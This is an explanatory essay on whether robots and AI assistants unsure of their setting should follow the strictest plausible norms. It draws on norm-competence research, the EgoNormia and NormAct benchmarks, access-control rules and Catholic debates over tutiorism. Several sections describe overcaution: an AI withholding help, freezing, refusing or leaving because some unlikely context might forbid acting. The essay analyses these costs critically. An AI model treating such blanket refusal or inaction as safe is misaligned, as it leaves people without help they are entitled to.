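# Following the strictest plausible norms when an AI is unsure of its setting: safety gains and costs

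## How does an AI work out which norms apply, and why is it often unsure?

Robots and AI assistants work in places where people already follow rules of conduct, and those rules differ from place to place. A hospital robot may speak up in the corridor but should keep quiet beside a sleeping patient. Often such a system cannot tell which setting it is in, so it cannot tell which rules apply. One simple policy, the strictest-norm rule, is to do only what every still-plausible setting permits. This protects people when the stricter guess was right, but deprives them of help when the looser one was.

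How well any such policy works depends on how well the system first turns what it perceives into a list of norms. People do this constantly, though nobody yet knows exactly how.

### What a norm is

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. Queuing for coffee is a norm because it meets both conditions, whereas putting milk in coffee is only a widespread preference because people don't demand it of each other. The definition doesn't specify how many people are "enough", but Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2017), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, suggest that it will typically be a majority and will vary with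 the community and the type of norm. The context is the kind of situation the agent is in: the room, the time of day, the event under way, who is present in what role, and the agent's own role.

Norms come in three types. A prescription tells the agent to do something, a prohibition tells it not to, and a permission leaves the action open. Each norm also has a prevalence, the share of the community that complies, and a normative demand, which is how strongly people insist. English has a ladder of words for demand, from "suggested" up to "required" for prescriptions and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" for prohibitions. Prevalence and demand usually rise together, though when a custom is dying out people may go on demanding it after many have stopped doing it. In the formal version a single scale holds all three types, with 0 for prohibited, 0.5 for optional and 1 for prescribed. (The degrees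 of demand also matter when norms collide, since a system can then compare what each violation would cost.)

Malle and colleagues also propose that the norms for a context form a network. Each node is an instruction and how strongly it is demanded, and a link between two nodes represents the probability that the same context activates both. Strong, widely shared norms are at the core and weaker ones at the edge. In their early data, the share of people who named a norm fell from 94% for the most common one in a scene to 21% for the eighth. If they are right, a machine should be most unsure about the norms at the edge, where people agree least. The evidence for an actual network is thin, though, and consists mostly of how people's answers cluster and a modest tendency to mention widely shared norms first.

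### What a mistaken context costs

In the same paper, people looked at pictures of everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and wrote down what one is supposed to do there. Of the norms they named, 95% applied to only one scene. If that held generally, a robot that mistook a boardroom for a jogging path would follow norms that were nearly all wrong for the setting, and would miss the ones people there expect it to follow.

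The 95% figure is too clean, and it covers only prescriptions. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) took the ten norms that people most often named for each of eight scenes. They found that 87.5% of prescriptions and 82.5% of permissions appeared for only one scene, but just 48.8% of prohibitions did. Uniqueness was easy to find because the scenes included places as different as a cave, a beach, a library and a public restroom; two restaurants would presumably share many more norms. In a second experiment, participants saw a scene and judged actions one at a time, half from that scene's list and half from other scenes' lists. They accepted 95% of the scene's own prescriptions and 51% of those from other scenes. So a norm can apply in a place even if nobody thinks to mention it there, and a robot with the list for the wrong scene would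 be wrong about perhaps half of it.

Prohibitions matter most to a cautious policy because they determine which actions are out of bounds, but people are less reliable at identifying which prohibitions belong to a setting than which prescriptions do. On a standard measure of how well participants distinguished a scene's own norms from ones imported from elsewhere, where zero is chance, they scored 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions. They also took about 1.5 seconds to confirm one of a scene's own prohibitions, against 1.1 seconds for a prescription. Malle and colleagues suggest that entering a place brings to mind what to do there, while people think of a prohibition only when someone considers the forbidden act. Designers will therefore never get a complete list of prohibitions by asking people what a place forbids.

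Some mistakes about the setting are worse than others. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017), from the same line of experiments, reports how participants judged actions that others had named as allowed elsewhere. They accepted 75% of these actions on a jogging path and 43% in a library. Behaving in a library as if it were a jogging path will therefore break more norms than the reverse mistake, and most of the appeal of erring on the strict side comes from that asymmetry.

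### Two routes from perception to norms

Malle and colleagues say there are at least two ways for a machine to infer which norms apply from what it perceives, but they leave open which of them the human mind uses.

On the first route, the system recognises the context as a whole. It gathers features until one context is clearly more likely than the others, then loads that context's norms. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) sketches this for a nurse-assistant robot. The robot starts with about a dozen broad contexts that an image classifier can tell apart, such as a hallway, a break room and a patient's room. In the patient's room the norm is to be quiet, but the robot should answer if the patient asks a question and announce itself if it is delivering medication. The designers deal with these apparent contradictions by splitting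 the context into variants, according to whether the patient is alone, with a doctor or with a visitor.

An AI can recognise the general context and still be unsure which variant of it applies. Suppose the robot brings a tray of medicine and sees someone in ordinary clothes beside the bed. The hospital's custom might be to wait outside while a doctor examines a patient, but to go in and announce oneself if the person is only a visitor. The robot has recognised the room, but it can't tell which of the two norm sets applies because it can't see whether the person is a doctor or a visitor. The 2019 paper identifies relations of this kind (this person, in this role, doing this, in this space) as the hard part of recognising contexts, and concludes that machines of the time could not recognise them. Splitting contexts more finely makes each norm set more accurate, but it also makes it harder to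 choose between them.

On the second route, individual features activate individual norms, and the system never classifies the overall setting. A sleeping person activates "keep quiet", and a lectern activates "don't interrupt the speaker". This produces the right norms when features appear in their usual combinations. But a lectern left in a corridor will activate lecture-hall norms even when there is no lecture. And in the patient's room, the sleeping patient activates a norm of silence while the medicine activates a norm of making an announcement, and the system has no classification of the setting to determine which norm gives way.

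Each extra doubt on this route can also double the number of candidate norm sets. If the robot is unsure whether the patient is asleep, whether the bystander is a doctor and whether somebody left the door open on purpose, and each answer determines whether a norm applies, there are up to eight candidate sets.

The two routes can help each other. Many norms are specific to one kind of place, so a few norms activated by single features may be enough to narrow down the context. The system can then use its guess at the context to predict further norms, and check them by watching how people behave. Confining the system to a nursing home or a cafeteria also helps, because the possible contexts are few and their signs are well known, but a general-purpose assistant isn't confined in this way.

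### Writing down an uncertain norm

A robot in what looks like a library can be unsure of two separate things. It may not know whether the place really is a library, and it may not know whether libraries forbid talking. Sarathy and colleagues have a notation for the second doubt. They attach an interval [α, β] to each norm, with both numbers between 0 and 1 and α no larger than β:

[α, β] :: in(library, X) ⇒ forbidden(X, talking)

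The idea comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of reasoning with evidence that allows for ignorance. The lower number, α, measures how far the evidence supports the norm, and the upper number, β, measures how far the evidence leaves the norm possible. The centre of the interval shows roughly how true the norm is, and the width shows how much evidence is missing. In the library example, the obligation to be quiet gets [0.9, 1], which is confident support. An obligation to talk gets [0, 0.3], so it is fairly confidently false. The prohibition on talking gets [0.3, 0.6], which has a middling centre and leaves a good deal of uncertainty.

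A cautious system needs to distinguish divided opinion from missing evidence, and a single number can't do this. A value of 0.5 could mean that a thousand people answered and split evenly, or that nobody has been asked. An interval separates the two cases, with [0.5, 0.5] for the even split and [0, 1] for no answers. Asking more questions would help a great deal if nobody has been asked, but not at all if a thousand people have already split evenly.

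The intervals narrow as evidence comes in. For each new piece of evidence the system mixes its old numbers with the values that the new evidence supports:

α(new) = p₁ · α(old) + p₂ · α(evidence)

and likewise for β. Take p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1 for illustration, and let a flat "yes" count as 1 for both numbers and a flat "no" as 0. Starting from total ignorance, [0, 1], a "yes" gives [0.1, 1]. A "no" after that gives [0.09, 0.9]. The width has gone from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81, and it would have done so whatever the answers were; only the centre depends on which way people answered. Sarathy and colleagues ran their algorithm on the judgements of 30 participants per scene, for a library and a jogging path, with four actions common to both. The intervals closed in on the share of people who had said yes, separately for each place, so that running came out as acceptable on the path and unacceptable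 among the books.

The interval assumes that the agent is in a library. To judge whether it is, the system also needs a probability for each candidate context. A robot could have very narrow intervals for libraries and for bookshops and still not know which of the two it is in. The strictest-norm rule mainly addresses this uncertainty about context.

### How well current systems recognise the applicable norm

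*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models, which take images or video together with text, on 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 first-person video clips. The questions favour cases where norms conflict. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so keeping a safe distance competes with helping. The model must pick the most appropriate of five actions and the best justification for it, then mark every action that would be sensible. Two people checked each question, and the team removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the video.

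Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, getting both the action and the justification right on 53.7% of questions. Humans scored 92.4%, and always giving the same answer would have scored 25.3%. Of the errors the team classified on 100 representative questions, over 70% were failures of reasoning about norms and under a quarter were failures of perception. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the 53.7% is a poor guide to the newest ones. The annotators were all from the United States.

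The third task, marking every sensible action, deserves more attention than the headline score because it comes closest to what a cautious policy needs, which is to know the permitted set, meaning all the actions a context's norms allow. Rezaei and colleagues scored it by overlap, which is the number of actions on both the model's list and the human list divided by the number on at least one of them. Humans scored 85.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model at picking the single best action, scored 56.7%, and GPT-4o scored 55.9% without seeing the scene. So a model can be fairly good at picking the best action and still be poor at identifying all the acceptable ones.

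Choosing from a list is also easier than noticing a norm in the middle of a job. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 550 simulated scenes built around eleven everyday tasks, such as crossing a road, fetching an object or using a dish. In every scene, the agent can reach its goal while either following or breaking a norm. The instruction doesn't mention the norm, but the evidence for it is in view. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each planned a sequence of actions for every scene. They reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. Compliance was zero for washing a dish after using it and 0.7% for staying out of private rooms.

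Naming a broad category of norm, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the actual rule raised it to 63.8%. With one planner held fixed, Zhao and colleagues also compared other kinds of help:

| What Gemini 3 Pro received besides the image and the goal | Goal reached | Norm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| Five general norms from a large database | 83.6% | 24.5% |
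| The broad category of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| A hint from a small model trained to spot relevant norms | 74.2% | 50.2% |
| A human-written description of the relevant facts in the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% |

The general norms barely helped, while a plain description of the scene that mentioned no norm tripled compliance. The planner has apparently learned the norms well enough but fails to connect them to the scene, which is a failure of activation on either of the two routes. The description result deserves somewhat less weight because whoever wrote the descriptions knew which facts mattered, and identifying those facts is a good part of the task. Retrieval can still help. On held-out EgoNormia questions, giving GPT-4o five examples from similar situations raised its score from 39.8% to 49.2%. Those examples matched the context, whereas nobody had checked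 whether the database norms in NormAct were relevant.

NormAct is a simulation with short tasks and coarse actions, and its designers say its norms are not universal. Still, the gap between goals reached and norms followed is so wide that more lenient norms probably wouldn't close it.

### Whether a system registers its own doubt

Any policy for acting under doubt needs the system's doubt to be roughly accurate, a property called calibration. When a well-calibrated system gives a context an 80% chance, that context turns out to be the real one about 80% of the time. Neither benchmark's scores measure this. EgoNormia's headline score counts right choices, and NormAct's counts goals reached and norms followed, so a lucky guess scores as well as a choice made with well-founded confidence. Zhao and colleagues call for "uncertainty calibration" and safe fallback behaviour in deployed systems.

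In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) tested whether a robot could tell if a place was of a familiar kind. They drove a Pepper robot, which learned [α, β] intervals by asking a person yes-or-no questions, through ten places on a university campus. The robot compared its camera images with the scenes it had already learned, and judged correctly for four of the five places of new kinds and four of the five of familiar kinds. Ten places is a very small sample, and flagging an unfamiliar place is a different skill from noticing that a scene could be either of two familiar ones.

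In NormAct, planners given no hint failed in 47.3% of all trials because they never inferred the relevant norm. A rule to follow the strictest plausible norms can't help in these cases, because the planner never considered a strict reading of the scene and so was not unsure whether to follow it.

Poor calibration causes errors even when the system's list of possible contexts includes the right one. Any workable policy must ignore contexts below some level of probability, or a robot in a library would also have to behave as though it might be at a funeral. But if a system gives a 2% chance to settings that turn out to be real 20% of the time, a 5% cut-off will exclude settings whose norms it should have followed.

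## What exactly does the strictest-norm rule tell an AI to do?

The strictest-norm rule starts from a list of candidate contexts, each with a probability and a permitted set, and gets from there to an action in three steps:

1. Drop every context whose probability is below the plausibility threshold, ε.
2. Keep only the actions that every remaining context permits.
3. Choose the most useful of those actions.

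In symbols, with p(c) for the probability of context c and P(c) for its permitted set:

K = {c : p(c) ≥ ε}

A = ⋂ P(c), over every c in K

K is the set of contexts that are still plausible, and A is the set of actions that every context in K permits. The system picks the action in A that best serves its task. Once a context is in K, its probability doesn't matter, so a context with a 6% chance rules out the same actions as it would with a 60% chance.

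### A robot with a message

A hospital robot with a message for someone has stopped just inside a room. It doesn't know whether the room is a family lounge (L), a recovery ward (W) or an isolation room (E). It can speak the message aloud, show it as text on its screen, or leave. The lounge's norms permit all three actions, the ward's forbid speaking, and the isolation room's permit only leaving. The table gives the probability the robot assigns to each room and the value of each action there, in arbitrary units.

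| | Lounge (L) | Ward (W) | Isolation room (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Speak aloud | 10 | −20 | −20 |
| Show text | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Other ways of deciding need these payoffs, but the strictest-norm rule doesn't. It needs only the permissions and an order of usefulness, in which speaking comes first, then text, then leaving. What the robot does then depends on ε:

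| Threshold ε | Contexts still plausible | Actions they all permit | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | L, W, E | leave | leaves |
| 0.05 | L, W | show text, leave | shows text |
| 0.10 | L | speak, show text, leave | speaks aloud |

### How much the threshold decides

The evidence and the norms are the same in every row, but the robot goes from saying nothing to talking out loud in what may be a recovery ward. Its behaviour changes when ε passes 0.02 and again when it passes 0.08, the probabilities of the two stricter rooms. The instruction to follow the strictest plausible norms therefore gives little guidance until someone chooses a value for ε.

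Choosing the threshold ε sensibly requires considering the stakes. A hospital that sets ε at 0.05 has decided that delivering messages is worth a 2% chance of breaking the isolation room's norms. A designer could also set a lower threshold for contexts whose norms guard against serious harm, as most people probably would. But that requires weighing harms against benefits, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

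Dividing contexts more finely can also make the robot less careful. Suppose designers split the recovery ward into two contexts, one where the patient is asleep and one where the patient is awake, and the robot gives each a 4% chance. Both forbid speaking. At ε = 0.05 the robot now ignores both and speaks aloud, even though the chance that it is in the recovery ward is still 8%. With enough splitting, every context would fall below the threshold and the rule would have no norms to apply.

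One repair is to apply the threshold to actions instead of contexts. In the example, speaking is permissible with probability 0.90, showing text with probability 0.98 and leaving with probability 1. The designer sets a minimum probability, β, that an action must meet. A β of 0.95 rules out speaking, so the AI shows text. Splitting the ward into two contexts doesn't change this result, because the probabilities of the two halves add up to the same total.

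*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) gives a formal rule of this kind for physical safety. A shield is a filter that blocks an agent's unsafe actions, and a POMDP is a mathematical model of an agent that sees its surroundings only partly. This shield allows an action only if it is safe with probability at least β under every belief the agent might hold. Suppose the hospital robot can tell from its camera only that the chance of an isolation room is between 1% and 6%. The probability that text is permissible could then be as low as 0.94, so with β at 0.95 the shield would block it. A robot whose probability estimates may be poorly calibrated could use this extra margin, but it would then act even more cautiously.

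### Three versions of "strictest"

In the hospital example, the permitted sets are nested. The ward permits everything the isolation room permits, and the lounge permits everything the ward permits, so the isolation room is the strictest. Contexts often can't be ranked like this. Suppose the robot has ruled out the isolation room and could be in either the recovery ward or a darkened room for patients with migraine, where a lit screen is forbidden and a low voice is fine. Neither room is stricter than the other, and three versions of the rule that gave the same answer before now give different ones.

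The rule could tell the system to pick the strictest context it might be in and behave as though it were there. This is simple, and the robot's behaviour at least fits some real place. But the ward and the dark room have the same number of prohibitions, so counting them doesn't settle which is stricter, and whichever the robot picks, it may break a norm of the other. It would also follow the chosen context's prescriptions. If robots must disinfect themselves on leaving an isolation room, a robot that assumed it was in one would disinfect itself after visiting the family lounge.

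**One version combines the prohibitions norm by norm, without ranking the contexts.** The robot obeys both the ward's ban on speech and the dark room's ban on screens, so it leaves. Of the three versions, only this one guarantees that the robot won't break any of the real context's prohibitions, as long as that context is in K. It matches the formula above if the norms are all prohibitions and permissions. (A prescription rules out everything incompatible with it, so two contexts with opposite prescriptions can leave the permitted set empty.) The drawback is that the robot follows a stricter code than either room has.

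**Take the highest normative demand against each action.** Let d(a, c) measure how strongly people in context c object to action a, from 0 for no objection to 1 for forbidden. Each action gets the score

D(a) = the largest d(a, c), over every c in K

and the system blocks any action that scores above a set limit. Say speaking is forbidden in the ward and scores 1, while a lit screen in the dark room is only frowned upon and scores 0.3. With a limit of 0.5, the robot shows the text. This version makes use of the difference between rude and forbidden, which the other two throw away. In exchange it tolerates mild breaches, and somebody has to measure demand on a scale that means the same thing in every context. If the designer drops the limit and has the robot choose the action with the lowest score, the result is close to maximin, which picks the action whose worst outcome is best.

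### Actions that no norm mentions

All three versions need a policy on actions that a context's norms don't mention. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) call the two options prohibitive closure, which forbids an action until someone permits it, and permissive closure, which permits an action until someone forbids it.

SocialBot is a dialogue agent that learns what each user lets it tell other people, and it uses prohibitive closure to protect privacy. In one test dialogue, Plato tells it not to share his taste in drinks with Socrates, then adds that it may share what he thinks of juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot declines to answer, because a prohibition overrides a permission when the two overlap and neither falls wholly within the other. A permission can override an explicit prohibition only if it comes later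 and is no broader. SocialBot replied correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues, but its developers wrote those dialogues, which covered only one kind of action.

Prohibitive closure makes the strictest-norm rule very strict, since the robot may do only what somebody has expressly permitted in every plausible context. Permissive closure makes the rule too lenient. Malle and colleagues found that people can't list a place's prohibitions from memory, so any list a robot works from will have gaps, and the robot would treat each gap as a permission. Olson and colleagues suggest prohibitive closure for sensitive acts such as sharing someone's information, and permissive closure for simple ones such as walking or sitting. That seems sensible for a hospital robot too, though someone still has to decide which acts are sensitive.

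### How quickly the options shrink

Adding a context to K can remove actions but never add any. If each context permits a given action with probability 0.9, independently of the others, then the chance that all of them permit it falls quickly:

| Plausible contexts | Chance that all permit the action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.35 |

A robot with twenty possible actions and ten plausible contexts would keep about seven of those actions, even though each context is fairly lenient. Those seven are unlikely to be the useful ones, because the actions acceptable in every context tend to be things like waiting and leaving.

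Independence is too pessimistic an assumption, though. Two hospital wards share most of their prohibitions, so adding a second ward to the list rules out few additional actions. If a robot has eight candidate norm sets only because it is unsure about three features of a room, the eight sets contain only three doubtful prohibitions, and the robot loses at most the actions those three forbid. The loss depends on how many different prohibitions the plausible contexts contain in total. A home robot will probably keep most of its options, whereas a general-purpose assistant, which could be talking to almost anyone about almost anything, is closer to the case in the table.

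### The case for the rule

The rule's main attraction is that its users don't have to decide how much benefit would justify a harm, such as how many delivered messages are worth waking one patient. A hospital's staff would disagree about that, and most of them would rather not answer.

Scheutz and Arnold (2016), in *Feats without Heroes*, give a further reason for relying on norms, which is that a robot in an emergency has little time and can't reliably predict the consequences of its actions. It may therefore rely provisionally on a norm to choose what to do. With perfect information, they say, it could calculate which action has the highest expected utility.

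Scheutz and Arnold's examples don't always favour the strictest norm, however. In one, a patient writhing in pain in an elder-care home asks a robot for a painkiller a few hours early. The robot has clear instructions not to give out medication without a doctor's consent. The doctor, who is away for two hours, has said an early dose would do no harm but hasn't authorised one. Under the strictest norm, the robot would withhold the drug, but Scheutz and Arnold allow that relieving the patient's agony may outweigh the protocol. So they support falling back on norms when consequences are unclear, but leave open which norm to use.

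The rule is also easy to audit. Given the list of contexts, their probabilities, the permitted sets and ε, an inspector can work out by hand what the robot should have done. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, says that clear rules in general are predictable, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate, but also have drawbacks. The strictest-norm rule does make it harder to trick the robot into speaking in a ward, because every context that forbids speech has to be pushed below ε, and that is harder than making the lounge look like the best guess. Tricking the robot into doing nothing is much easier, since a fake isolation sign on the door may be enough. An audit is also only as reliable as the probabilities it uses. If an image classifier gives an isolation room a 2% chance, the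 inspector can compare that figure with past results but can't rederive it.

The strictest-norm rule can also protect against rare, severe harm. Suppose the robot makes fifty such visits a day and its probabilities are accurate. About 45 will be to lounges, four to wards and one to an isolation room. A robot that always speaks will break the norms about five times a day, one that always shows text about once, and one that always leaves never will. Under the strictest-norm rule, no number of successful deliveries in lounges can offset a violation in the isolation room, because the rule doesn't add them together. This is an advantage if a violation could kill someone. In the payoff table, though, showing text in the isolation room loses only 2 units, and with ε at 0.01 the robot gives up all its deliveries to avoid that loss.

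This protection also ends at the threshold. With ε at 0.01, the AI ignores a context with a 0.9% chance, even if a mistake there would be catastrophic. Anyone who wants the rule mainly to prevent disasters therefore needs a very low threshold, which brings in more contexts and leaves the AI fewer options.

### The nearest work in robotics

No robotics paper appears to state the strictest-norm rule in this form, or to test it. Most work on robots and norms has been about learning the norms or obeying known ones. Ayub and Wagner's Pepper robot learned an uncertainty interval for each norm. They say a robot could reason about these intervals before it acts, but they don't test a method for this. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, gives the robot the house rules at the start. One experiment reverses some of the rules to test whether a model follows the rules it was given or just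 does what is customary. The robot never has to choose between two sets of rules that might apply.

The closest case is in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018). A robot has to throw away everything in its workspace except things that belong to someone. It finds a wallet and estimates a 0.75 probability that throwing it away is forbidden. The robot spares the wallet if 0.75 is above a threshold the user has set, and otherwise throws it away. This threshold applies to a single prohibition, and the user can set it high. With the caution of ε = 0.05, the robot would spare anything with more than a 5% chance of having an owner, and would presumably leave most of the rubbish where it was.

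*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) simulates an agent that gathers apples alongside three experienced agents and infers from their behaviour which of 68 possible norms they follow. The agent obeys a norm only once it is at least 95% sure that the norm exists. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say a threshold may be suitable when violations are serious enough, but a 95% threshold is far more permissive than the strictest-norm rule, under which the hospital robot obeys a norm that has a 5% chance of applying.

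Even so, the agent adopted too many norms. By the end of a 300-step run with five real norms, it had typically found 83% of them, but only 32% of the norms it had adopted were real. In one case it concluded that nobody was allowed to move while more than 55% of the river was dirty, when in fact the others cleaned the river regularly and it never got that dirty. Some of the extra norms overlapped and so would have hindered the agent little, but invented ones like the ban on moving would hinder it a lot. A learner with a 5% threshold would presumably adopt many more of them. The strictest-norm rule doesn't include a check on whether the listed norms are real, so the robot will also obey any prohibitions on the list that don't exist.

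The closest formal match to the strictest-norm rule comes from research on physical safety. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) considers every state the agent could be in, however unlikely. It allows an action only if the agent will still be able to stay safe afterwards, whatever it then observes. The strictest-norm rule checks only one action at a time. It would let the hospital robot squeeze in beside a bed if every plausible context permitted that, even if the robot couldn't then get out without waking the patient.

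### A precedent in access control

Computer systems that control access to files and records often have several rules that apply to the same request. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language* (version 4.0 draft, 2024), a standard for writing such rules, has several methods of combining them. Under "deny-overrides", the combined result is "deny" if any rule returns "deny". This is the norm-by-norm version of the strictest-norm rule, with applicable rules in place of plausible contexts. The standard describes a case where a person and the company that holds their data each write part of the disclosure policy. Under deny-overrides, either can block a release.

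The parallel gives the rule only limited support, because the standard also offers "permit-overrides", under which a single "permit" grants access, and "first-applicable", under which the first relevant rule on the list determines the result. A hospital would choose permit-overrides if it wanted any one doctor's emergency authorisation to be enough to open a patient's record. OASIS leaves the choice to whoever writes the policy, so strictness is one option among several. Access control is also an easier problem, because a computer can always refuse a request, and refusing is usually harmless.

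### A precedent in moral theology

Catholic theologians argued for much of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries about what a person may do when unsure whether a law forbids an act. They called the opinion that the law applies the "safe" one, since nobody breaks a law by obeying it needlessly. Tutiorism, from the Latin for "safer", was the view that a person in doubt must follow the safe opinion. Its main rival was probabilism, which the Dominican Bartholomew Medina first set out in the sixteenth century. Medina held that a person may act on a well-supported permissive opinion, even if the strict opinion has better support.

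The schools differed mainly in how much support the permissive opinion needs:

| School | When one may act on the permissive opinion | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorism | Not even when it is the most probable | Alexander VIII condemned it in 1690 |
| Milder tutiorism | Only when it is most probable | Theologians abandoned it |
| Probabiliorism | When it is more probable than the strict opinion | It largely disappeared |
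| Probabilism | When it is solidly probable, even if the strict opinion is more so | Most nineteenth-century theologians accepted it |
| Laxism | Even when it is only slightly probable | Innocent XI condemned it in 1679 |

These are in effect different plausibility thresholds, with rigorism's at zero. The comparison is loose, because "probable" then meant roughly "worthy of a sensible person's assent". According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Probabilism*, many probabilists thought an opinion was normally probable if five or six notable theologians independently agreed on it, so its opposite could be probable too.

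The leading rigorist was Sinnichius, an Irish professor at Louvain, who claimed that one may not follow even the most probable of probable opinions. The Holy Office condemned this claim on 7 December 1690 as one of the "Errors of the Jansenists", who belonged to a severe Catholic movement. The decree is in Catholic Fidelity's *Source of Catholic Dogma 1200-1300*. Catholic Answers treats tutiorism as another name for rigorism and counts it as condemned, whereas Connell's *Tutiorism* says the Church never formally condemned the milder version. Connell adds that theologians all reject it anyway, because it would impose an "intolerable burden" and expose good people to endless anxiety. An AI would not suffer the anxiety, but its strictness would still burden the people who go without its help.

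Probabilists also made a more legalistic argument that a doubtful law does not bind. They held that a law obliges people only once the lawgiver has made it known, and that the lawgiver hasn't made it known well enough if there are solid reasons to think it doesn't apply. Their opponents replied that this argument assumes what it needs to prove when the strict opinion is clearly more probable.

Some of the cases they discussed were about context, as the robot's is. Catholics could not eat meat on Fridays. On the probabilist view, someone with good reason to think Friday hadn't yet begun could eat it, even if it was more likely that Friday had. But nobody could resolve the same doubt in opposite ways to escape two duties. A priest who ate meat because Friday might be over could not also put off Compline, the last prayer of the day, because Friday might not be over. Combining norms one by one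 avoids this kind of cheating, since the priest would skip the meat and say the prayer at once.

According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, probabilists also refused to apply their doctrine where another person's established rights were at stake. Someone who has probably paid a debt, but isn't sure, can't treat it as settled. On the prevailing view, they must pay at least a share in proportion to the doubt. Most of the mistakes a hospital robot might make would affect other people. If patients in a recovery ward have a right to quiet, even a probabilist would likely tell the robot not to speak.

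## When does the rule leave an AI with nothing it may do?

The priest who wasn't sure whether Friday was over could obey both rules at once, but a robot that is unsure of its setting sometimes can't. If one plausible setting requires an action that another forbids, the strictest-norm rule excludes every option, including doing nothing.

### When one context is stricter than another

Context c is at least as strict as context d if its permitted set lies inside d's (P(c) ⊆ P(d)). This ranking is called a partial order because it leaves some pairs unranked, such as the ward and the dark room. Even without a ranking, a robot can obey every context's prohibitions at once if they all leave the same action open, such as waiting outside. With enough prohibitions, though, the robot might be useless.

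Prescriptions can leave the robot with no permitted action more easily than prohibitions can, because each prescription rules out every action that doesn't fulfil it. One prescription and one prohibition can be enough.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give the standard definition of a norm conflict. Two actions or states φ and ψ conflict when both are obligatory and they aren't possible together:

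Conflict(φ, ψ) ⇔ Oφ ∧ Oψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ)

O means "it is obligatory that" and ◇ means "it is possible that". A ban on speaking also fits the definition, as an obligation to stay silent. Ordinary logics of obligation handle such conflicts badly, since a single one lets you derive that everything is obligatory. The strictest-norm rule also fails when there is a single conflict, but by making everything forbidden.

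Kasenberg and Scheutz, however, are concerned with conflicts between norms that all apply. Under the strictest-norm rule, the conflicting norms come from different candidate contexts, only one of which is real. Some action is usually permitted in the room the robot is actually in, so it faces no moral dilemma. It is stuck only because the rule makes it follow the norms of every room it might be in.

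### The patient alarm

Suppose the hospital robot hears a faint beeping as it stops inside the room. This could be routine equipment, or it could be a patient alarm (A) that nobody has noticed, in which case the robot must call out. The alarm adds a fourth context to the earlier table:

| | Lounge (L) | Ward (W) | Isolation room (E) | Patient alarm (A) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak aloud | 10 | −20 | −20 | 10 | −20 |
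| Show text | 6 | 4 | −2 | −5 | −5 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| Permitted | all three | text, leave | leave | speak | |

The isolation room permits only leaving and the alarm permits only speaking, so no action is permitted in every setting. The ward would conflict with the alarm even without the isolation room, because it forbids speaking. The robot has no permitted action whenever it can't rule out either an alarm or a room where it has to be quiet. In a hospital, with a low plausibility threshold, that could be much of the time.

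Maximin still gives an answer, because some action always has the best worst case. Here it selects text, whose worst case is −5. Text is the only action that would break the norms of both the isolation room and the alarm, but it breaks neither badly. The strictest-norm rule can't take this into account, because a loss of 2 disqualifies an action just as a loss of 30 does. The version of the rule that scores actions by normative demand can also select text, but only if people in both settings merely frown on it.

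A designer might try to fix this by raising the threshold ε until some action is allowed, which drops the least likely contexts first. Real emergencies are rare, so the robot would often drop the emergency context and leave the room, which is the worst thing it can do if the alarm is real. Its choice would depend only on how likely each context is, even though the stakes are very unequal.

Hospitals also have priorities among norms, and an emergency overrides a request for quiet. A robot can apply this priority if it knows an alarm is sounding in a ward, but not if it is unsure, unless even a possible emergency overrides the need for quiet. In that case, the robot will shout at every beep that might be an alarm.

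### Why doing nothing is not a safe default

It is tempting to add a last line to the rule: if nothing is permitted, do nothing. But the norms already cover doing nothing. Malle and colleagues count omissions among the actions that norms govern, so a norm can forbid standing by just as it can forbid speaking. The worst number in the table belongs to a robot that quietly leaves during an alarm. If it froze on the spot instead, it would still have failed to call for help, and if the room turned out to be an isolation room, it would be standing where it shouldn't be. A stopped robot can also block a doorway that staff need to get through. (A language model's refusal is an omission too, though there the harm is usually harder to see.)

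People don't necessarily excuse a robot for doing nothing, either. *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, a 2015 paper by Malle, Scheutz and three colleagues, reported two online experiments with 316 participants in all. Participants read about a runaway train about to kill four miners. Either a repairman or a repair robot could divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one. Participants expected the robot to divert the train more than they expected the human to, and they blamed the robot more than the human if it didn't. They blamed the human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing.

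*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, a 2016 paper by Malle, Scheutz and two colleagues, reported three further studies that found the same difference. When the researchers varied the robot's picture, though, the difference appeared for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanoid one.

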